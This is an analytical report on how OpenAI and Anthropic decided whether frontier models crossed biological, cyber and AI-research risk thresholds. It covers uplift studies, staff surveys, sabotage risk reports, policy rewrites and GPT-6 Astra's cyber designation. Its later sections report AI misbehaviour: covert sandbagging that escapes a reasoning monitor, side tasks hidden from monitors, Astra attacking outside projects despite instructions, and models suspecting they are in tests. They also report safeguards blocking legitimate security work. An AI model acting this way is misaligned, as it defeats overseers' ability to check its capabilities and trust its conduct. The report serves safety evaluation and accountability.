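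OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours with a version that would not refuse. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience more than beginners, who would still lack practical skill and judgement. The model made errors that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The High threshold concerns novices, so this was some evidence that the agent fell below it. But the experts warned that the real danger was a persistent novice with resources.

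#### The reason OpenAI gave

OpenAI did not attribute its decision to any one test. It wrote that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and that the agent was a little better. Each recent improvement looked minor, but together such improvements could push a model over the threshold.

This is a sensible response to a real problem. A company that asks only whether each model is much better than the last can end up far above a threshold through many small improvements, without noticing. Anthropic recognized the same danger in its questions on harmless organisms, but went on to use comparisons with Sonnet 3.7 as evidence about CBRN-4.

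The reasoning also makes the decision hard to connect to any result. If the previous models are on the cusp of High, almost any improvement is enough, and the agent had improved at least on tasks that involve searching. It seems likely that the agent would have avoided the designation only if it had been no better than o3 at anything that mattered. A month earlier, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had said he expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model" to reach High, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological* (2025). That was a forecast, and OpenAI does not report deciding to apply the safeguards to a particular model before testing it, so its decision is less clearly separate from test results than Anthropic's.

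The accumulation argument also applies to o3. The agent and o3 performed similarly on most of the tests, yet OpenAI had released o3 below High in the spring. The results in the card do not show at what point between the two models the doubt became serious enough to act on. OpenAI may have had good reasons for drawing the line there, including the agent's ability to gather and use information by itself, but those reasons depend on judgement.

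#### The novice study

One part of the card looks like direct evidence on whether the agent helps novices. OpenAI recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology, and gave them a day to learn the product. The contractors then took two 60-minute quizzes with long written answers, one about abrin, a plant toxin, and one about anthrax. They could use search engines for both quizzes and the agent for one of them.

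| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The published margins imply that 0.6 corresponds to about 13 points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz. The observed effects were about 0.26 for abrin and slightly below zero for anthrax.

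It then tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6 and found no evidence that it was, with p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. These p-values are also evidence that the effect was smaller than 0.6, although failing to show that an effect is large does not normally show that it is small. A p-value of 0.95 for "larger than 0.6" means a p-value of about 0.05 for "smaller than 0.6", so the abrin results would have been fairly surprising if the effect had been that large, and the anthrax results very surprising. The abrin results are still consistent with the agent raising the average by around 15 points, or about a third.

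OpenAI's conclusion that the agent had no large effect on the quiz scores is fair. But the study cannot show whether the model had reached the High threshold, because the contractors used the product with its safeguards on, so low scores may only reflect refusals. Anthropic removed the safeguards in its planning trial, so the two studies measure different things even though both compare people with and without a model.

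Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI uses the result correctly, as evidence from its safeguard testing that users could not assemble dangerous knowledge from many harmless-looking answers. An hour is short even for that purpose, because OpenAI says an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months.

### Evidence that still had an effect

The two designations largely did not depend on the capability tests for the thresholds they concern. In the previous section's example, safeguards with little downside were worth applying if the chance that the model was over the threshold exceeded 2%, and it is hard to think of a written test that could have brought the chance that low for either model.

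Failures in the safeguard tests, by contrast, led to changes in the product. Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get harmful help from an early version of OpenAI's product and made 179 submissions. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, and OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was acceptable. UK AISI found seven attacks that worked across many questions, and OpenAI says it fixed these vulnerabilities before release. In 40 hours of testing, the research organisation FAR.AI found three weaknesses that let testers get past some layers of protection but not all.

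Anthropic tested its filters in advance by offering prizes to people who could break them, with Sonnet 3.7 as the underlying model. The testers found a few methods that might have worked, and Anthropic identified fixes for them. In Anthropic's standard tests of harmful requests, Opus 4 without the new filters had given slightly more harmful answers than Sonnet 3.7, partly because it knew more biology. When Anthropic repeated the tests with the filters on, the filters blocked every harmful answer to the biology questions.

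None of these results came with a published pass mark either. OpenAI's second-stage monitor, a model that checks biology conversations for dangerous content, caught about 84% of a deliberately difficult set of examples. OpenAI did not say in the card whether 70% would have delayed the launch. It argued that the layers together were enough, backed by bans for offending users and rapid repair of new weaknesses. No single score could settle an argument about the whole system, but readers still have to trust the Safety Advisory Group's finding that the remaining risk was small enough.

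Capability tests also affected models without a provisional designation. Sonnet 4 would have needed ASL-3 if its results had looked like those of Opus 4, so the planning trial and Deloitte's report mattered a great deal for that model. The same card discusses the Opus 4 results at greater length, although they had less influence on Opus 4's safeguards.

### Sound precaution or unaccountable testing?

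Supporters see both decisions as good practice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's article *Risky Business* suggests that other developers copy OpenAI's precaution, detailed system card and outside testing. Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies and concluded that these do not provide strong evidence that language models can help amateurs make biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests made the risk plausible and could not exclude it.

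The people who worked on the Opus 4 decision took the possibility seriously. Jared Kaplan told Perrigo that "our modeling suggests" someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID with the model's help. Anthropic was more guarded in its system card, where it said that it did not know how uplift measured in a test translates into real uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. It has also acknowledged that its staff disagree about how large the risk is.

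Those who worry about accountability can point out that nobody could have proved either company wrong. If a test result cannot change a decision, outsiders cannot use it to check that decision, and often they cannot tell what the test measured. Ho and Berg write that, for most tests other than public benchmarks, they could do little more than take the companies' word. They accept that some details are too dangerous to publish but doubt that this explains every omission. For instance, it would not be dangerous to publish the possible range of scores in the planning trial.

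They also think that companies have an incentive to test too little or to report less than they find, since a finding of danger brings extra work and delays. This is the strongest part of the objection. Wrongly ruling out a threshold is the more dangerous error, so loose use of test results is tolerable in the Opus 4 designation. It is much more worrying for Sonnet 4, which was released under ASL-2 despite two scores above the exclusion mark, and for CBRN-4, where most of the tests had no such mark.

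A developer could easily combine precaution at the lower threshold with strict tests at the other decision points. It could announce beforehand that it will apply the safeguards to a model whatever the tests show, and publish fixed scores for the models it intends to clear and for the next threshold up. Ho and Berg suggest that outside bodies do more of the testing and that companies run larger human studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every release. Either change would give outsiders results that the company had not chosen to suit the release.

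Anthropic came closer than OpenAI to making its decision traceable because it disclosed choosing its safeguards before it knew whether they were needed. OpenAI disclosed its reasoning about accumulated progress, but without an earlier decision or a fixed score, readers cannot tell whether an agent that only matched o3 would have launched under ordinary safeguards.

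## When exclusion rests on judgement: Anthropic's higher thresholds and its 2026 rewrite

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards because it could not show that the model was below the CBRN-3 threshold. Within nine months it had similar difficulty showing that its models were below two higher thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for advanced biological weapons. This time it declared that its models had not crossed them, relying mostly on the judgement of its staff and outside experts. It then replaced the policy that had required it to prove this.

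### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

In the 2025 policy, a model reached AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic worried that such models might speed up AI progress until its methods of assessing risk no longer worked, and saw the ability as an early warning of wider autonomy. A model at the threshold needed ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level.

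Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, "roughly reached" the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could easily have ruled out the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic therefore surveyed 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool. None thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. Anthropic added that the model would struggle to investigate problems, work with colleagues and stay on course for several weeks as a junior researcher does. But it thought that models with highly effective scaffolding, meaning the software and tools built around a model, might not be very far from the threshold. The company wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult".

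When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had saturated most of the automated tests, and Anthropic said they no longer provided useful evidence for exclusion. It based its decision primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic also published a wider risk report that month. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of that report, the company's finding of very low risk from automated research also depended on this survey.

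Anthropic summarises the result as 0 out of 16, but five of the 16 people first answered differently. Eleven said the model was unlikely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding, three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Several of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each turned out to have been judging an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

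It was reasonable to check surprising answers, but Anthropic does not report following up with any of the 11 people who said no, and checking only the "yes" answers can only lower their number. Anthropic also did not set in advance how many "yes" answers would prevent it from excluding the threshold. It said only that if a model had reached AI R&D-4, it would expect many "yes" answers across most or all areas of its work.

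A bigger problem is that the question was whether the replacement was possible "with over 50% probability". Someone who put the chance at 40% should have answered no, and 16 such people would have produced the same unanimous result. The survey can therefore support the claim that the model had probably not reached AI R&D-4, but it cannot show that the model was as far below that threshold as the policy required.

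The staff's comments are better evidence. Some said the model had enough "raw power" for the job and sometimes finished a week's work in under a day with some human help, but that it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of context in large codebases. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Doubling someone's output is still a long way from replacing them. Nobody thought the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the one before it.

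One test result weighed against exclusion. On a task to make a small piece of code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, exceeding the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic had set as the equivalent of 40 hours of expert work. The 427-fold result was more than double what the model achieved with the standard setup, so the standard setup had substantially understated its ability, at least on this task. Anthropic concluded that the model might be limited more by its tools than by its own capability, and called its case for exclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model".

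### Did Anthropic make the required showing?

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report meeting the AI R&D-4 standard for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. Sabotage here means harmful action by the model itself. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. It explained that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like", and that it did not want to rely on them alone.

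Version 2.2 of the policy, then in force, put the burden of proof on Anthropic. On one reading, the company met it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had a report from the testing teams, a critique from a separate internal team, and comments from outside experts. They found that Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, a very demanding threshold. On this reading, the sabotage report was an extra precaution.

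On the other reading, Anthropic failed to make the case and supplied the required safeguard without the designation. The system card for Opus 4.6 supports this fairly directly. In it, Anthropic wrote that it was in a "gray zone" where "the margin to the threshold is unclear", cited "uncertainty around whether this threshold has been reached" as a reason for the report, and compared its approach to its provisional designation of Opus 4. If the margin was unclear, Anthropic had not shown that it was large enough, so this reading fits the text of the policy better.

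For Opus 4.6 the two readings differ little in practice, because the model already had ASL-3 security and Anthropic wrote the argument that the threshold called for. Three differences remain. First, the sabotage report came out after the launch, although the policy required safeguards before release. Second, if Anthropic had treated the model as being at AI R&D-4, it would also have had to rule out the next threshold, AI R&D-5, which is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. It had only preliminary measurements for that. Third, the public record lists Opus 4.6 as not having crossed AI R&D-4, so nobody outside Anthropic could cite a designation as a warning.

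The question matters more for Opus 4.5, because Anthropic did not carry out a full safety case for it, relying instead on a preliminary audit of the model's behaviour and a strong belief that it could make an argument at least as good as the one it had published for Claude Opus 4. If Anthropic did not properly exclude AI R&D-4 for Opus 4.5, it released the model without a document required by its policy. The exclusion was stronger for this model, though, because it had only just reached the benchmark scores and even its heaviest users were unanimous.

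Anthropic acknowledged that writing the reports anyway under the new arrangement let it stay within its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases". This is sensible for a safeguard that takes as little effort as a report, but it also means that the company can pass a threshold without having to declare that it has.

### What a sabotage report has to prove

Unlike a capability test, a sabotage risk report assesses whether a model is likely to cause a catastrophe by its own actions, given what it can do, what it tends to do and what safeguards surround it. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that this risk was "very low but not negligible".

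The argument still depends on showing that the model lacks certain abilities. METR (2026), which reviewed the report, lists its main claims. Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. It considered the model very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from its assessment. It also argued that the model's limited ability to reason opaquely and carry out complex long-term plans would make ambitious harmful actions very difficult under the company's security and monitoring. The last two claims are exclusions, so the same doubts about elicitation and deliberate underperformance apply to them as to any other exclusion.

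The system card contained some evidence against them. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors. Anthropic had also used the model extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. It did not think this was a significant risk for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no dangerous goals in the model. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since a misaligned model might influence the tests that looked for such goals.

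The report also covers only part of the concern behind AI R&D-4. Its argument is about sabotage, but a perfectly obedient model could still speed up AI research beyond what a company can safely manage.

### The higher biological threshold

Anthropic had no comparable document for CBRN-4, the threshold that concerns help for state weapons programmes. In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that the model did not cross this threshold, but that the exclusion was "less clear" than it would like. It repeated both statements for Opus 4.6.

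The main evidence was a trial in which biologists with doctorates had to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders scored the protocols and counted critical failures, of which 18 were possible. Anthropic reports results for three models:

| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |
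| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |

Anthropic cited Opus 4.6's slightly weaker result as a reason for finding that it did not cross CBRN-4. But groups given more days consistently scored higher and made fewer critical failures, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of an extra day. Anthropic acknowledged that the different conditions might explain some of the differences. The trial provides stronger evidence that experts using any of these models still produced protocols that would not have worked.

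Anthropic also lowered the trial's warning threshold. It had registered an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures as an important signal, but changed this to fewer than 1.8 after more analysis and expert advice. It argued that the new threshold better reflects the obstacles people meet when they turn a complex protocol into laboratory work. The change made no difference for Opus 4.6, which averaged 6.6 failures, but a later model that averaged three would trigger the old warning and not the new one.

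Other tests no longer supported exclusion. Opus 4.6 was the first model to exceed the lower bound on all six computational biology tasks, whereas Opus 4 had been clearly below it on four. Opus 4.6 also scored 60% on SecureBio's questions about harmless organisms, while biologists with doctorates averaged 14% on a subset of them. It beat human experts on a new computational biology test as well.

In a second trial with people, 20 molecular biologists had up to 20 hours to write reports on new biological methods. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat the result as worrying only if the difference was significant and some participants fully succeeded. Experts found no plan highly creative or likely to work, so the second condition was not met. More than a dozen specialists who questioned the model found that it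 sped up research but did not consistently produce new ideas. They also noted that it invented citations and was poor at judging which ideas were promising.

All this makes it plausible that Opus 4.6 was below CBRN-4, but it does not clearly satisfy the 2025 policy's first criterion, a compelling account of the threat. By its own description, Anthropic had a "limited understanding" of the threat actors, the relevant capabilities, and how these translate into real risk, partly because it lacks access to restricted information. A defender of the decision can answer that several kinds of expert evidence agreed, and that a private company will never know much about state weapons programmes.

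An unresolved result would also have had different consequences at the two thresholds. If Anthropic could not rule out AI R&D-4, it could write a report instead, but if it could not rule out CBRN-4, its policy would not have let it release the model. This does not show that the prospect of a blocked release influenced the CBRN-4 finding, but an outside reviewer would have been most useful there.

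In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3 but thought the company's system for reaching such decisions had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy two weeks after the sabotage report. It said three problems had together made the old policy unworkable. The first was the "zone of ambiguity", in which models had clearly approached a threshold but nobody could say whether they had passed it. The others were a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone. Anthropic had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could comply easily, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

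Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists, for each threshold, what the company plans to do by itself and what it recommends for all frontier developers. The recommendations are much stricter. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on early detection. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably bypass the safeguards or exploit stolen weights, which would probably require security against state-level theft. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

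The 2026 rewrite also replaces the tiered safety levels with arguments for safety. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" to name its existing protections, but it no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. Instead, it describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers that argument should cover. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, which has to discuss whether its models have crossed a threshold, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify that risk.

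The thresholds have also kept changing. The latest wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| | 2025 policy | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | AI R&D-4: replace an entry-level researcher. AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerate progress | Compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress |
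| Advanced biological weapons | CBRN-4: substantially help a moderately resourced state programme | Significantly help an expert-backed team cause harm far beyond COVID-19 | Replace scarce world-leading specialists for a well-funded team, with harm at least comparable to COVID-19 |
| Unresolved result | Act as though the model has crossed | No general rule | No general rule |

#### A higher threshold for AI research

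Version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold, which Anthropic had found hard to rule out for Opus 4.6. GovAI notes that a single threshold, equivalent to the old AI R&D-5, replaced both earlier ones, and that Anthropic dropped its commitment to write an affirmative case at the lower one. Risk Reports may still contain much of the same analysis. The new threshold was far enough beyond current capabilities that Anthropic could rule it out with more confidence.

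According to METR, Anthropic's February Risk Report used the old threshold to argue that Opus 4.6 fell short of the new one. Anthropic reasoned that if the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers, it could hardly automate the work of whole research teams. The inference is sound, but it will no longer apply once a model can replace entry-level researchers.

The new threshold has also been difficult to measure. Version 3.0 could be read as saying that doubling the rate of progress means doubling researchers' productivity, and on that reading the median answer in the Opus 4.6 survey would already have met the threshold. In April, Anthropic clarified that it does not mean this. A footnote to the current policy shows how large the difference is. If the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means about 81-fold growth, because two years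 of growth happen in one.

The July revision added that the pace of progress must actually rise. If AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it down by as much, Anthropic does not consider this part of the threshold met, because the trend would then probably continue and not accelerate. This fits a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but a company could rely heavily on AI researchers for some time without crossing it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wanted another threshold somewhere between Opus 4.6 and the start of runaway progress. Anthropic says in the policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

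In July 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the new threshold, because the model was "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. This is still a judgement, but Anthropic claimed a wide margin, which it had not done for Opus 4.6.

#### The biological threshold after 26 May

Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, revised Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2). The only reason Anthropic gave was that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

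The revision lowered the scale of harm required, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it or worse, but raised the ability required. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team. Now it must functionally substitute for experts of whom there may be only hundreds in the world, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes could take a weapon from design to deployment. The baseline is what such a team could do with the best AI models of 2023.

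A model that gives a capable team significant help, without replacing the specialist the team lacks, could therefore have crossed the February threshold and be below the current one. The new definition is more precise and partly answers Anthropic's complaint that it did not know what to test for. It also makes it easier to rule out a crossing in the respect that Anthropic's tests measure most directly. Anthropic has now defined its upper biological threshold three times in 14 months, so a reader comparing two statements that a model "does not cross" it needs to know which definition each one used.

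### What remains of the default

The new policy omits the instruction to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when its status is unresolved. For automated research, Anthropic considers the threshold met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds, so the burden of proof is reversed and an inconclusive result leaves the model below the threshold.

Some of Anthropic's thresholds are still worded cautiously. One, added in 2026, concerns misalignment in AI systems that people rely on heavily in high-stakes settings and that have wide access to sensitive assets. It applies if it is "plausible" that these systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, so a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic cannot dismiss that possibility. Anthropic expects to be able to argue that such sabotage will not happen. Another threshold is met if the pace of AI progress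 doubles and Anthropic finds it plausible that automation was a substantial cause. Anthropic's plan for ordinary biological weapons keeps the ASL-3 protections in place, so new doubts about that threshold do not require a new decision.

One argument for the rewrite is that it eases the pressure to rule out thresholds that would be burdensome to cross. If a Risk Report cannot block a release, its writers have less reason to play down what they find. GovAI also welcomes the reports' coverage of some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which a rule about public releases could miss.

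thezvi objects that nothing in the new policy has to happen before a release, and that Anthropic decides for itself whether its own argument is strong. On his view, the safety levels were valuable to outsiders because they bound the company to measures that might later prove expensive, or at least forced it to admit that it had not taken them. Anthropic does commit to delaying development until it has a strong argument if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if they all have strong safety measures that it has not matched. But both commitments apply only to models that it has found to be over the automated research threshold or expects to be soon.

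Anthropic could have gained the benefits of the rewrite without dropping the rule everywhere. At the higher biological threshold, its plan now consists mainly of wider filters and advice to policymakers, which are much less burdensome than a pause. It could have promised those measures for any model it cannot show is below the threshold.

Outside review has the same gap. Anthropic must commission a review of a Risk Report if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that the company has concluded is over the automated research threshold. A model whose status is unresolved does not trigger this duty, although a second opinion would help most with such models. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, even if Anthropic has not reached a conclusion about the model.

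## Confirming a provisional designation: GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI issued a "cannot rule out" statement about Astra's hacking ability. It found that the model was Critical 25 days later, on 1 September, and began to release it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. No other prominent case has gone from a provisional designation to a confirmed one before release. By contrast, nine months after Anthropic provisionally placed Claude Opus 4 at a biological threshold, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

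In brief, a model is Critical if it can build working attacks on unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can carry out a new kind of attack on such systems, end to end, given only a high-level goal.

### From a benchmark to working attacks

OpenAI started with ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each step towards running its own code on the target. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The scoring is generous, since a flaw counts in full if one of five attempts succeeds. OpenAI also suspected contamination. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then succeeded by using a different published flaw recalled from memory.

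OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship model, and wrote much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another internal test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets modelled on software that OpenAI uses, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one.

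The assessments led by OpenAI's own experts matched the wording of the threshold most closely. The experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel (the core of the system) in a laboratory. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents.

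After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser that escaped the sandbox, the barrier that normally confines a web page. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

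Without the check on the browser, OpenAI would have counted a success against a weaker target than the threshold describes. A strict reader might count the experts' second request as human intervention, although it specified only which version to attack.

### Did the evidence fit the threshold?

OpenAI does not say which of the two conditions Astra met. In September it wrote that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This wording is closest to the first condition, but it leaves out "all severity levels" and is looser than "without human intervention". The published expert assessments cover only two targets, so whether Astra can attack "many" hardened systems is a matter of judgement.

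Irregular, a security firm and the only outside company whose cyber capability tests appear in the system card, gave a more qualified answer. It tested Astra on real software and hardware without planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

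Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used products, including one that let an attacker run commands on a database server. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra's browser attack worked only because the sandbox was switched off for the test.

Irregular's results are compatible with OpenAI's. Astra could fail under one tester's conditions and succeed under another's, and OpenAI's experts gave it the source code, dozens of helpers and up to 41 hours, which may have been more than Irregular allowed. OpenAI's two successes are good evidence that the ability exists but weaker evidence that it extends to many hardened systems. Irregular's results count against the finding on that second point.

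Better evidence on the second condition came three months after release, on 1 December, when UK AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate weak point. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models were told only to take administrative control of the company's research systems and had to work out the rest. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The calculation that turns a run of failures into an upper bound on the success rate can also turn a run of successes into a lower bound. If the runs were independent, 11 successes out of 11 put GPT-6 Astra's true success rate in that set-up above about 76%.

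The test was easier than a real attack. UK AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and some Windows protections did not run. A router error also let the model reach internal services without first breaking in from outside, so it skipped a step that an end-to-end attack would need. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The result still supports OpenAI's finding, because the model did most of what the second condition describes, with no human help.

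### Why OpenAI could confirm a hacking threshold

Testers can install a browser on their own machine and let a model attack it. They can see whether the attack works without harming anyone outside the laboratory, and the browser's makers can fix the flaw once the testers report it. Testers cannot do the same with a pathogen, so they have to use only harmless substitutes.

The two thresholds also have to be tested differently. Critical in cybersecurity concerns what a model does by itself, which can be tested by running the model. Astra's browser attack took 41 hours of machine time. High in biology concerns what a novice can do with the model's help, so testing it requires human participants. The laboratory trial described earlier used 153 novices over eight weeks and did not settle the question.

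The same system card contains both kinds of decision. In biology, OpenAI decided to "precautionarily" treat Astra as High, based on four written tests. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer.

| Proxy test | Indicative score for High | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
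| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed the mark on three of the four tests, but on one of them only if its refusals count as knowledge. OpenAI thinks that two of the tests may be saturated, and it calls the adjusted scores a "conservative upper bound". Its biology decision therefore rests partly on an estimate of the most that the model might know, and OpenAI adds that further laboratory studies may change the conclusion. Its cyber decision rests on the model's attack on the browser, which no later study could undo.

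OpenAI opens the card's chapter on dangerous capabilities by writing that Astra "reaches" Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. It makes clear only in the biology section that the High designation is a precaution, so readers can miss this difference.

Confirmation also avoids a problem with the card's exclusions, because a model could deliberately score low on a test but could not fake a working attack. OpenAI ruled out Critical in biology because Astra scored below the indicative mark on four further tests, though it came fairly close on one, scoring 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. It also ruled out High for AI self-improvement. Both conclusions assume that Astra was not underperforming on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared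 with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. It has not reported that Astra sandbags without instructions.

### What each announcement set in motion

OpenAI tightened its controls that summer for two reasons. In July, agents in one of its cyber tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. Doubts about Astra's own abilities came soon afterwards. Both led to more isolation and monitoring, so it is easy to attribute a control to the wrong one.

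| Occasion | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's; isolated its training systems; held back larger training runs for later versions of Astra |
| "Cannot rule out" Critical, 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules; restricted network and tool access; strengthened encryption of the weights; monitored the model's reasoning and actions in all work with tools; promised tests by government agencies and safety organisations |
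| "Meets" Critical, 1 September | Limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with other vetted defenders to follow; announced similar monitoring for customers' use |

The 28 August restart of the largest held-back training run belongs in the first row. OpenAI allowed it after introducing new requirements for the training environment, and did not withdraw any designation. The controls on Astra continued, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists among them an evaluation of the model's behaviour that could block its internal use.

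Under the limits on cyber work, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept attack for users with ordinary access, and 92% for users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate security work. OpenAI warned that its monitors might also stop tasks unrelated to security.

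Outside testers had little time before the release. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, had three days. UK AISI studied Astra's behaviour and how easily its reasoning can be monitored, but could not finish the part of the study on monitoring Astra while it works as an agent.

UK AISI's findings concern the safeguards, not the designation. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In results UK AISI published on 28 September, the rate of completed attacks was 29.2%, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The classifiers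 meant to block such attacks were off, and Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

OpenAI's own test had looked much better. It planted decoy systems that a model could break into instead of doing its assigned task. Astra never tried to break into them, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. A designation can therefore be confirmed while it is still uncertain whether the safeguards are enough.

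### Did the provisional stage change what OpenAI did?

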